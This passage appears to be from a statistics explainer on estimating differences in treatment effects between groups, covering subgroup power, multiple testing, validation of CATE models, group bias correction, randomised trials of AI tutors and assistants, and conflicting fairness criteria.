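$$\text{SE}(\text{ATE}) = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n/2}+\frac{0.25}{n/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 460.$$

To compare the groups, the analyst estimates an effect in each and subtracts. With 60% of students in A and 40% in B, the two variances add:

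$$\text{SE}(\text{gap}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{0.6n}+\frac{1}{0.4n}} = \frac{2.04}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2.8\times 2.04}{0.092}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}900.$$

The gap needs more than eight times as many students because its standard error is twice as large and the gap is smaller than the ATE. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) uses the same reasoning but assumes that a difference between groups is half the size of the main effect. Half the effect with twice the standard error takes $4^2=16$ times the sample. The multiple is lower in the invented course because the gap is about 70% of the ATE.

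A trial of 460 students would have only a 16% chance of detecting the gap. To be significant, the estimate would have to reach about 19 points, twice the true gap, so any significant estimate from a trial that small would exaggerate the gap.

Audits of real systems often have far less data than they need. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, calculates that 8,000 patients per group would give only a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates. None of its 78 subgroups was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

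Data from outside the trial can help a little. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) reports simulations in which two methods of borrowing such data raised the power to detect a difference by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Simply pooling the two datasets produced too many false positives, because the outside population differed from the trial's.

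Some decisions don't require the comparison. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) distinguishes quantitative interactions, where the effect differs in size between groups, from qualitative ones, where the intervention helps one group and harms another. If tutors cost nothing, only a qualitative interaction would be a reason to treat the groups differently. The gap in the invented course is quantitative, so a school with a tutor for everyone could ignore it when deciding whom to tutor, but a school with 2,000 places would have to consider it.

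### Significant in one group but not in the other

Suppose a trial has 1,000 students and the estimates happen to equal the true effects. The estimated effect in Group A is 16.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1, and is clearly significant. In Group B it is 7.5 points, with a standard error of 5.0, and is not significant ($p=0.13$). The 9.2-point difference between the groups has a standard error of 6.5 ($p=0.16$), so these data can't rule out equal effects, and it would be wrong to report that tutoring works in A but fails in B.

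The mistake is easy to make even when the effect is the same in both groups. If tutoring added 13 points in both groups, a trial of 460 students would find a significant effect 58% of the time in A and 43% in B, because A is larger. About half of such trials would find a significant effect in exactly one group.

EGAP therefore recommends testing the difference itself, the coefficient $\delta$ in the interaction regression, using either its standard error or a simulation. The simulation assumes that the treatment has the same effect on every student, equal to the estimated ATE, and fills in each student's missing outcome accordingly. The analyst then redraws the random assignment thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one.

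According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, one likely reason so many small studies appear to find interactions is that they treat a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another as evidence that the effects differ. In its example, a study has 80% power to detect an effect. If a follow-up adds a second group with no effect and keeps the same number of people per cell, it has 51% power to detect the difference between the groups. If the effect is instead 70% smaller in the second group, a follow-up to a 100-person study needs 800 people to reach 80% power.

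### Searching many subgroups

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots* (2026) simulates trials with 500 patients and forms subgroups from combinations of their characteristics. Even with a minimum of 60 patients per arm, each trial yields 190 to 230 subgroups. If the treatment worked equally well for everybody, testing each subgroup at the 5% level would produce about ten false positives on average.

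One defence is to name the subgroups in a public pre-analysis plan before seeing any outcomes. Readers can then tell the few planned comparisons from the exploratory ones. Another is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests and an overall level of 5%, each test must reach $p<0.0025$. Detecting the gap between A and B as one of 20 comparisons would then take about 7,400 students instead of 3,900.

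Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, object that analysts who look only at registered subgroups miss much of what the data could reveal. They also describe a microcredit trial in Morocco where the plan failed. The researchers meant to predict, before the trial, which households were likely to borrow. Their model predicted poorly, so they formed the groups afterwards and risked the overfitting that the plan was supposed to avoid.

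With sample splitting, the analyst looks for differences between groups in one part of the data, by any method, and tests whatever turns up on the rest. Because the search never used the test data, chance patterns in that data can't have influenced which differences were chosen for testing. However, the test has a smaller sample, and its result depends partly on how the data happened to be split.

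### Checking a model of individual effects

Splitting also makes it possible to check a CATE model without trusting the method that produced it. Chernozhukov and colleagues treat the model's predictions, $S(X)$, as nothing more than a guess, and use held-out people from a randomised trial to measure how well the guess tracks real effects. Their best-linear-predictor test fits

$$Y = \alpha^\top X_1 + \beta_1[D-e(X)] + \beta_2[D-e(X)]\,[S(X)-E(S)] + \varepsilon,$$

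where $X_1$ contains control variables, such as each person's predicted outcome without treatment, and each person has weight $1/\{e(X)[1-e(X)]\}$. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the ATE, and

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\text{Cov}[\tau(X),S(X)]}{\text{Var}[S(X)]}.$$

A perfect model gives $\beta_2=1$. If effects don't vary, or the predictions are unrelated to how they vary, $\beta_2=0$. Rejecting $\beta_2=0$ is therefore evidence both that effects vary and that the model's predictions capture some of that variation.

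Consider an overfitted model of the invented course that gets the average right but doubles everyone's distance from it:

| Students | True effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| A, strong response | 30 | 47 |
| A, weak response | 10 | 7 |
| B, strong response | 25 | 37 |
| B, weak response | 5 | −3 |

Here $\beta_2$ is 0.5 because a 10-point difference in predicted effects corresponds to a 5-point difference in real effects. The model correctly predicts that weak responders in B gain least, but its prediction that tutoring harms them is wrong.

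The same problem shows up as poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if people with a predicted effect of $\delta$ gain $\delta$ on average. *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) reports that overfitting often makes predicted effects too large, and offers a measure of calibration error that also works in observational data with recorded confounders.

Sorted-group effects are a more direct check. The analyst ranks held-out people by predicted effect, divides the ranking into groups, such as fifths, and compares treated with untreated people within each group. In the example, the top fifth has a predicted effect of 47 points and a measured effect of about 30 points. Chernozhukov and colleagues then compare the characteristics of the top and bottom groups, which would show, for instance, that the students who gain most are nearly all in A.

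They applied these checks to the Moroccan trial, which covered 5,551 households in 162 villages. Access to microcredit had no significant effect on average profits. But when elastic net was used to predict effects, the fifth of households with the highest predicted effects gained about 10,700 dirhams, while the bottom fifth showed no clear change. The difference was about 11,800 dirhams, with a 90% confidence interval from 1,200 to 22,500. $\beta_2$ was 0.24, significantly above zero but far below one, so the raw predictions greatly overstated how much the effects differed between households. They found no significant variation in the effects on household consumption.

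Someone with limited places may care only whether the model puts people in the right order. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, measure this by comparing the average effect among the top fraction $u$ of a ranking with the effect on everybody:

$$\text{TOC}(u) = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{top } u] - \text{ATE}, \qquad \text{RATE} = \int_0^1 \alpha(u)\,\text{TOC}(u)\,du.$$

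The weights $\alpha(u)$ depend on which part of the ranking matters. Equal weights give AUTOC, which emphasises the people ranked at the very top. Setting $\alpha(u)=u$ gives the Qini coefficient, long popular in marketing. A ranking unrelated to treatment effects scores zero on both measures.

In the invented course, ranking students by their true CATE gives a TOC of 17 points for the top fifth and an AUTOC of 8.2. Ranking them by their risk of failing would put all of B first. The top fifth in that ranking would gain 5.5 points less than the average student, and the AUTOC would be −3.4, so choosing students at random would do better. The overfitted model scores as well as the true CATE because doubling the distances doesn't change the order. A good RATE therefore doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size.

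Yadlowsky and colleagues tested rankings on two large trials of blood-pressure treatment and found no significant evidence that effects varied, but they did find clear evidence of variation in a large marketing trial. A null result, however, may only reflect too little data. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning in Randomized Experiments* (2022) warns that machine learning can miss real differences when samples are small and there are many characteristics to search.

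### Using the same data to build and test a model

Few trials are large enough to set aside half the participants comfortably, and statisticians disagree about the best alternative. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts, called folds. It trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been used for testing, and combines the results. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, shows that treating those tests as independent gives too many false positives. When effects don't vary, each model fits noise in its training data, and the same noise is in the data used to test the other models. His alternative tests the folds in order and trains each model only on earlier folds.

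Chernozhukov and colleagues instead repeat the split many times, take the median p-value and double it. The doubling guards against the p-values' dependence on one another. In *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"* (2025), they rerun Wager's simulation of 1,000 people and combine the two approaches:

| Method | False positives, one split | Power, one split | False positives, 100 splits | Power, 100 splits |
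|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 8.4% | 81.0% | 0.8% | 84.3% |
| One training and one test part | 5.1% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 41.1% |
| Wager's sequential method | 4.7% | 62.7% | 0.03% | 64.7% |

Repeated cross-validation performs best, but Chernozhukov and colleagues don't expect that to hold generally, because it is unusually easy for these algorithms to learn that there is no effect at all. The sequential method looks safer.

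Repeated splitting also protects against a researcher who tries several random seeds and keeps the one with the most favorable result. In another simulation with no true effects, keeping the best of five seeds raised the average estimated gap between high and low responders from 0 to 0.14 standard deviations of the outcome with a single-split method, but only to 0.03 with 100 splits. Imai and Li, who proposed the single-split method, object in *A Comment on: Fisher-Schultz Lecture* (2025) that repeated splitting becomes too slow to be practical with complex models.

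### When predictions are wrong on average for a group

A model can pass all these checks on the whole population and still be wrong about a named group. People often average a model's predicted CATEs within a country, an age band or a sex and report the result as that group's effect. Persson and colleagues show that this average need not equal the group's true effect, even if the model learned from a perfectly randomised trial. They define group bias as the difference between the two:

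$$b_g = E[\hat\tau(X)\mid G=g] - \text{GATE}_g.$$

For example, the earlier model that left group membership out of its final regression made predictions that averaged 14.8 points in A and 10.3 in B, so its group bias is −1.9 in A and +2.8 in B. These errors cancel when averaged over the whole school.

Including the group in the model doesn't guarantee unbiased group averages. True CATEs that account for the group would average to the GATE, but estimated CATEs contain errors. A learner minimises error over everybody, and regularisation pulls unusual groups towards the overall mean, so a small group's errors may all be in the same direction and not cancel out. Persson and colleagues simulated two groups of 150 and 100 people and gave the group indicator to five kinds of learner, including causal forests and the DR-learner. The group averages were still biased, by amounts that varied with the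 learner. Any method's estimates would be noisy with so few people, so their platform data are stronger evidence.

If a model predicts relative effects, meaning the ratio of each person's chance of success with treatment to their chance without it, the plain average of those ratios usually differs from the group's ratio. The group's ratio is the average weighted by each person's chance of success without treatment. The plain average can be too low, although Persson and colleagues state that it can only be too high. Over the whole invented course, it is 1.275, while the true ratio is $0.59/0.46=1.283$.

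To test for group bias, the analyst subtracts the trial's own estimate of the GATE, $\hat\tau_g$, from the model's average for the same group, $\hat\tau^f_g$:

$$\hat B_g = \hat\tau^f_g - \hat\tau_g, \qquad \text{and reports a bias if } |\hat B_g/\hat\sigma_g| \ge 1.96.$$

The standard error $\hat\sigma_g$ comes from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. With several groups, the test uses a Bonferroni correction. An outside auditor could run the test without knowing how the model works, using only the predictions and the trial data.

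This check needs a lot of people. Detecting the 2.8-point bias in group B with 80% power would take about 9,800 students from B in a trial with equal arms, and B has only 4,000. If a school found no significant bias, that would be only weak evidence that there is none.

#### Correcting the bias

The obvious correction is to subtract $\hat B_g$ from every prediction in the group. But $\hat B_g$ is itself an estimate, and in a small group it may be mostly noise. Persson and colleagues subtract only a fraction $\gamma_g$ of it. The expected squared error that remains is

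$$(1-\gamma_g)^2 b_g^2 + \gamma_g^2\sigma_g^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } \gamma_g = \frac{b_g^2}{b_g^2+\sigma_g^2}.$$

Suppose a trial includes 400 students from B, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Without a correction, the error is the true bias of 2.8 points. Subtracting the whole estimate removes the bias on average but leaves a typical error of 5 points. Full subtraction is worse than no correction whenever the standard error exceeds the true bias, as it does here. Subtracting 24% of the estimate gives the smallest typical error, 2.5 points.

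In practice nobody knows $b_g$, so the analyst has to estimate the fraction too. Persson and colleagues offer two estimates and a simpler rule that subtracts the whole bias if the test is significant and nothing otherwise. Whichever they choose, analysts should check the corrected predictions against new data, because after full subtraction the predictions exactly match the results of the trial that supplied the correction, however noisy that trial was.

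Persson and colleagues tried this on an experiment at Booking.com, the travel platform, which randomly offered some users a free benefit for completing a hotel booking. Each arm had 18.5 million sessions. The groups were users' countries of origin, and the company had trained the model on a similar experiment a year earlier. The model's averages for countries covered a much narrower range than the experimental effects, as regularisation would predict. In the five largest countries, the estimated bias stayed within one standard deviation of the experimental effects. In the smallest, it ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations, although some of that spread must be noise in the experimental estimates.

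All the corrections cut the largest positive bias from more than 4 standard deviations to just over 1. Full subtraction also made the largest negative bias worse by almost one standard deviation, while the shrunken corrections did not. One of the two estimated fractions gave the closest match to held-out experimental effects.

#### What the correction does to decisions

Better estimates of group averages don't necessarily lead to better choices of whom to treat. Persson and colleagues also used public data from the advertising company Criteo on 14 million randomised ad impressions. They divided users into five groups by their predicted chance of buying without an ad, set an invented revenue and cost, and showed ads wherever the predicted effect justified the cost. Full subtraction changed the predictions most and lost the most profit. Subtracting one of the two estimated fractions also produced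 a significant loss, but subtracting the other did not, nor did correcting only after a significant test.

Profit can fall because the correction shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount. That fixes the group's average, but it can push people whose predictions were already accurate across the treatment threshold. The order within each group stays the same, so a rule that treats the top 100 people in each group would choose the same people as before.

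Correcting group bias can change how the groups rank, sometimes to the disadvantage of the group whose effect the model had overstated. The model without group membership predicted the same effect for every strong responder, so a lottery among them gave B some of the places. Removing the group bias exactly would change the predicted effects to 30.9 points for A's strong responders and 26.2 for B's, and every place would go to A. The correction makes predictions more accurate at the group level, but anyone who wants B to have some of the places has to pursue that separately.

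### Whether effect models mislead policymakers

Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, argue that most fairness techniques are a poor fit for effect models in government. They reason that those techniques suit models that make decisions, while effect models mostly inform officials who then decide. If a programme helps a linguistic minority less because it is not available in their language, officials need to see that difference to fix it, and equalising the estimates would hide it. They make an exception for models that directly determine who is eligible.

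They think the greater danger is that officials will misunderstand the model. People tend to defer to tools they can't inspect, and a model that estimates an effect for every individual looks more precise than it is. It may also encourage officials to restrict a universal programme to the people with the largest estimated effects, even if the differences are trivial, and to overlook benefits of universality such as less stigma and simpler administration. Groups may also appear to respond differently because they received different treatment. In one training programme they cite, men were more likely to learn trades and women to prepare for lower-paid service jobs, so a lower estimated effect for women was partly due to the training they received.

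Rehill and Biddle acknowledge that there was no evidence either way on whether effect models cause such harm in practice. The held-out tests above are also a reasonable answer to their concern about false precision. Wager points out that validating a model takes far weaker assumptions than estimating every CATE correctly, and that a researcher with a poor model will be unable to show that effects vary. Officials could require the results of those tests, with sorted-group effects and their margins of error, instead of individual predictions. Chernozhukov and colleagues add a reason not to avoid effect models altogether, since the average effect on profits in Morocco hid large apparent gains for some households.

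Rehill and Biddle object to treating a large effect as a sign of who deserves help, and validation does not answer that objection. They discuss a study in Niger in which very poor people benefited more from cash transfers sent by mobile phone than from transfers in physical cash. Households without phone coverage would gain less from the mobile scheme because they are worse off in another way, so an accurate model would rank them last.

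## What randomised trials show about who gains from AI tutors and assistants

Trials of AI tutors and assistants have differed on who gains most. In Argentina, an AI assistant helped less educated adults more than better educated ones. In Sierra Leone, an AI tutor most helped students who were already good at maths. The British government expects its own, similar AI tutors to help disadvantaged pupils most.

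### Work done with an assistant

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave a business problem to 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, studied a short report, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant built on GPT-4.1. Afterwards everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The main comparison, which the researchers registered in advance, was between people who had completed more than half of a post-school degree and people who had completed less. Scores are in standard deviations (SD) of the less educated group without AI:

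| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, no AI at any stage | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, AI during the task only | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The assistant closed three quarters of the gap on the task. The two groups' gains differed by 0.41 SD (standard error 0.12), which is unlikely to be due to chance. After the assistant was removed, the gap was 0.10 SD smaller among people who had used it (standard error 0.12), which could be due to chance.

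The assistant wrote much of the text that earned the high scores. Among people who used it, 64% pasted a complete passage of its text into their reply, and people who hand in similar text will get similar marks. Cruces and colleagues point out that only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated participants with AI scored near the maximum. A ceiling on the scores is therefore an unlikely explanation, but copying could still be one. Two smaller problems are that a third of the people who entered the experiment dropped out, though at similar rates with and without AI, and that about 13% of the control group seem to have used AI anyway.

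In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, all in their first year. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half could see an AI assistant's diagnosis of each customer's problem and its proposed solution, which they could send, edit or ignore. On average, access raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale but did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

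The researchers also divided agents into fifths by their earlier ratings, a split they do not describe as pre-registered. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth, 0.19 in the next and 0.08 in the middle. It had no significant effect in the second-highest fifth and lowered ratings by 0.28 points in the top fifth.

Luck may account for part of this pattern. Some agents land in the bottom fifth because they had a run of harsh customers, and their ratings tend to recover with or without AI, just as ratings at the top tend to slip. Comparing treated and untreated agents within the same fifth removes this problem, and Ni and colleagues write that random assignment gives them that comparison. But their estimates are suspiciously large for an assistant that only helps with the opening of a chat. They imply that using it in every chat would raise ratings by 2.1 points in the bottom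 fifth and cut them by 1.5 in the top fifth. Repeat contacts are a safer measure because they were not used to sort agents into fifths, and they rose by 0.9 percentage points in the top fifth ($p<0.05$). Some harm to the best agents is therefore plausible, though probably less than the ratings suggest.

Ni and colleagues conjecture that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents handle several chats at once. Among the top fifth, using the assistant increased the time agents spent away from a given chat by 24% ($p<0.1$) and slowed their replies by 9%. The experiment did not randomise how agents divided their attention, so it can't show that divided attention caused the lower quality.

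Most of the earlier workplace studies that Cruces and colleagues review also found larger gains for weaker or less experienced workers. In an experiment with 758 consultants, for example, performance improved by about 43% among those who started in the lower half and 17% among the rest. But an AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs had no significant average effect on revenues and profits, because strong businesses gained and weak ones lost. In a university debating competition, AI also helped stronger debaters more.

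### Learning that remains without the tool

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Teachers used it in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with students working in pairs on a shared device. On a test at the end, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

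The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of initial maths skill (0.07 to 0.32). On average, two students in the same school and grade who started one SD apart would end up 0.19 SD apart in ordinary classes and 0.38 SD apart in Gemini classes. Google preregistered the trial but does not say in its report whether the plan included this comparison.

The regression also gives an estimate for students who start behind. At a baseline score of zero, which is close to the mean, the estimated effect is 0.250. For a student one SD lower, it is

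$$\hat\tau(-1) = 0.250 - 0.195 = 0.055 \text{ SD}.$$

This figure of about +0.06 is very uncertain. The two coefficients have standard errors of 0.111 and 0.060, and the standard error of their difference also depends on their covariance, which Google does not report. If the covariance is zero,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.111^2+0.060^2} = 0.126,$$

and the 95% interval runs from −0.19 to +0.30. Even the most favourable covariance would leave zero inside the interval. So the trial can't tell us whether weaker students gained a little, gained as much as the average student, or lost ground.

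The estimate also assumes that the effect changes linearly with prior skill. That may be wrong, because the results differ sharply by grade. Grade 8 gained 0.35 SD, while grade 7 did 0.08 SD worse with Gemini than without it ($p<0.05$). The researchers had planned to estimate effects by grade before seeing the results, but grade 7 had only 16 classrooms, and standard errors are often too small with so few. Google tested prior skill and grade separately, so if grade 8 students also started with higher scores, which seems likely, part of the apparent effect of prior skill may really be a difference between grades.

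In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, a post announcing the results, Ghahramani (2026) writes that most students benefited. Average effects cannot show that, because a mean gain of 0.26 SD could come from large gains for a minority and none for everyone else.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial with students in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, students spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches without giving answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and practice software. Scores rose by 0.04 SD per term, or about 0.06 over a school year, although the yearly estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

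Based on earlier research, we would expect roughly that result from Khan Academy without AI. The trial tested the whole package, and students made little use of the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Almost all of them tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

The effect per term rose by only 0.013 SD for each SD of earlier maths achievement (−0.07 to +0.09). Oreopoulos and Low had registered this and their other group comparisons as exploratory. The result does not contradict the one from Sierra Leone. Nearly all the Tennessee students had started out behind, so the trial provides little evidence about strong students. The average effect was also small. Even if the slope were as large relative to the average effect as in Sierra Leone, it would be only about 0.03, well within the margin of error.

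Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either Python or game theory in a single session. A random two thirds could use GPT while they studied, and everyone then took an exam without it. In each course, the researchers compared GPT's effect on exam scores by university ranking and by prior knowledge. In all four comparisons, the estimated effect was more favourable for stronger students, by between 0.03 and 1.13 exam points for each step on a three-step scale. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers call the comparisons exploratory. The largest estimates came from the Python course, which had only 27 students in its control group.

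Students who tried a problem first or checked GPT's answer did better in the exam than students who copied the answer or didn't use the tool. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try first or check. Yi and colleagues calculate that such behaviour accounts for 14% to 32% of the link between students' backgrounds and their exam scores. But the calculation covers only students with GPT, and stronger students would probably score higher without it too. It therefore does not show that stronger students gain more from AI, or explain why they would.

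Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, spend three days learning about large language models. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. ChatGPT raised average performance. The students who gained most had high "AI interaction competence", the ability to write good prompts and to filter and check the answers. Those with little of it gained less or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained.

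That finding is fragile. Students assessed their own competence before the trial, so the measure may partly reflect confidence. The design also splits 179 people across seven combinations of ability and treatment, leaving about 26 in each, which is very few for detecting differences in effects. Anand and Idan say their control variables were pre-specified, but they describe the characteristics they tested for differences in effect only as plausible.

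### Why some trials narrow gaps

In the table below, a positive number means that the stronger group gained more, which widens the gap. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Trial | Who is compared | AI available during the measured task? | Extra gain for the stronger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues, task | More and less educated adults | Yes | −0.41 SD (−0.65 to −0.17) |
| Cruces and colleagues, later questions | The same adults | No | −0.10 SD (−0.33 to +0.13) |
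| Ni and colleagues | Top and bottom fifths of agents | Yes | −1.10 rating points |
| Google | Students one SD apart in maths | No | +0.20 SD (+0.07 to +0.32) |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students one SD apart in maths | No | +0.01 SD per term (−0.07 to +0.09) |
| Yi and colleagues | Students one step apart in university ranking or prior knowledge | No | +0.03 to +1.13 exam points, none significant |
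| Anand and Idan | Students with different grades or prior knowledge | No | No clear pattern |

The gaps narrowed where researchers measured work done with AI, but no trial clearly narrowed a gap in what people could do without it. The Argentine experiment is the best evidence that this distinction matters, because it measured both outcomes in the same people. Its two estimates are 0.31 SD apart, about 1.8 standard errors if their errors are unrelated, and more if people who did well on the task also tended to do well on the later questions. Those questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they measured understanding and recall more than lasting skill.

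AI help with a task can reduce learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without it. A version restricted to tutoring avoided this harm.

The Kenyan entrepreneurs and the debaters do not fit this explanation, because they had AI available and the stronger ones still gained more. The kind of task may matter. An assistant that can write most of a good answer raises everyone's work towards its own standard, but with business advice the owner still has to judge which suggestions suit the business and carry them out. This is a guess, and none of the six trials randomly assigned people to different kinds of task. Cruces and colleagues also note that more capable systems could weaken or even reverse the narrowing they found, and GPT-4.1 is already well behind current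 models.

Differences in take-up don't fully explain who gains. At Alibaba, the bottom fifth of agents used the assistant in 39% of chats and the top fifth in 18%, which could make access more valuable to weaker agents. But the estimated effect of use shows the same pattern as the effect of access, so more frequent use can't be the whole explanation. In Argentina, 81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated participants used the assistant, a difference too small to explain much. In Sierra Leone, teachers decided when classes used Gemini, and 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours. Stronger students may have got more out of each hour, but Google could not link conversations to individual test scores because students shared devices. Low take-up matters most in Tennessee, where it leaves the effect of frequent tutor use unknown.

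Prior skill does not have a consistent effect either, partly because it means something different in each trial. The less educated Argentines had all finished high school and could follow a business report. The weakest students in Sierra Leone may have lacked the maths to make use of a tutor's questions. Google suspects that motivation, digital literacy and reading ability are the main barriers for students who start behind. Its results do not support reading ability as a barrier, since the effect barely changed with reading scores (−0.03 SD per SD, standard error 0.06). Working in pairs may have helped weak readers, but the trial did not test that.

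Skill in using AI is a more promising explanation. In Argentina, more educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were less likely to paste in its entire answer. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent longer on the task did much better on the later questions than those who finished quickly. These findings don't show that teaching people to use AI differently would close a gap, because the people who chose to work carefully may have differed in other ways.

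Anand and Idan gave randomly chosen novices in the ChatGPT group a map of the topics to study and a suggested order. Scores varied less among those who received this guidance. That suggests some structure can make results more even among novices, though it doesn't show that novices would catch up with advanced students.

### Effects by protected attribute

Only two of the six trials report effects by protected attribute. In Sierra Leone, the tutor's estimated effect was 0.083 SD larger for girls, with a standard error of 0.093. Girls in ordinary classes scored 0.32 SD below boys with the same starting score, so a difference of that size would close about a quarter of the gap. But the data are also consistent with the tutor helping boys slightly more.

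Oreopoulos and Low report the widest set of comparisons, all per term:

| Group | Difference in effect from other students (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | +0.021 | 0.021 |
| Black students | −0.008 | 0.022 |
| Hispanic students | −0.004 | 0.021 |
| Students eligible for free or reduced-price meals | +0.005 | 0.020 |
| Students in special education | +0.002 | 0.029 |

These estimated differences are all close to zero, but so is the average effect. The interval for the difference between Black students and other students runs from −0.05 to +0.04, and the estimated effect on other students is 0.04, so Black students could have gained nothing or nearly twice as much as their classmates. The row for school meals is the most relevant to the British government's hope, and it shows no sign that poorer students gained more.

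The Alibaba and Argentine researchers also recorded participants' sex and age, but they divided their main results by performance and by education. They could have reported effects by sex as well with little extra work. The Alibaba experiment, with nearly 6,000 agents and 390,000 customer ratings, had far more data for such a comparison than either school trial.

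## Fairness criteria and the conflicts between them

A fairness criterion specifies what ought to be equal, usually by naming a quantity that must be the same in every group. Whether a difference in who gains from a tutor is unfair depends on the criterion used. Some criteria apply to a model's predictions, some to who gets the treatment, and others to people's outcomes. Meeting one criterion often means violating another, sometimes because it is mathematically impossible to meet both.

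### Criteria for predictions

Suppose a school wants to flag students who would fail without a tutor. Let $F=1$ for a student who would fail, let $S$ be the model's predicted chance of failing, and let $\hat F=1$ if the school flags the student because $S$ is above some threshold. Each of these criteria requires a probability to be the same for every group $g$:

| Criterion | What must be equal | Formula |
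|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Of students with a score of $s$, a share $s$ would fail | $P(F=1\mid S=s,G=g)=s$ |
| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of flagged students who would fail | $P(F=1\mid\hat F=1,G=g)$ |
| Equalised odds | The false positive rate (flagged students as a share of those who would pass) and the false negative rate (unflagged students as a share of those who would fail) | $P(\hat F=1\mid F=0,G=g)$ and $P(\hat F=0\mid F=1,G=g)$ |
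| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate (flagged students as a share of those who would fail) | $P(\hat F=1\mid F=1,G=g)$ |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that equalised odds fits well with the aim of accuracy, because a perfect model always satisfies it and a model that works well only for the majority does not. *FairBalance* (2021) describes equal opportunity as a relaxed version that ignores false positives. A school assigning tutors might accept this version, because a student it flags by mistake gets some help she didn't need, while a student it misses goes without help she needed.

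A model can meet one of these criteria and violate another. In the invented course, every student in group A has a 50% chance of failing without a tutor, and every student in group B has a 60% chance. A model that predicts exactly those figures is perfectly calibrated. But if the school flags every student whose predicted risk is above 55%, it flags all of B and none of A, so the false positive rate is 100% in B and zero in A.

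A real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why they occur together.

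### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The proof needs only counting. Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of a group who would fail. The school flags a fraction $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so correct flags make up $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. If precision is PPV (positive predictive value), each correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who would pass, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

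$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first fraction can differ, and it differs whenever prevalence does. Take two groups of 1,000 students, a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3:

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 500 | 300 |
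| Correctly flagged (70% of those who would fail) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (30% of all flags) | 150 | 90 |
| Would pass | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

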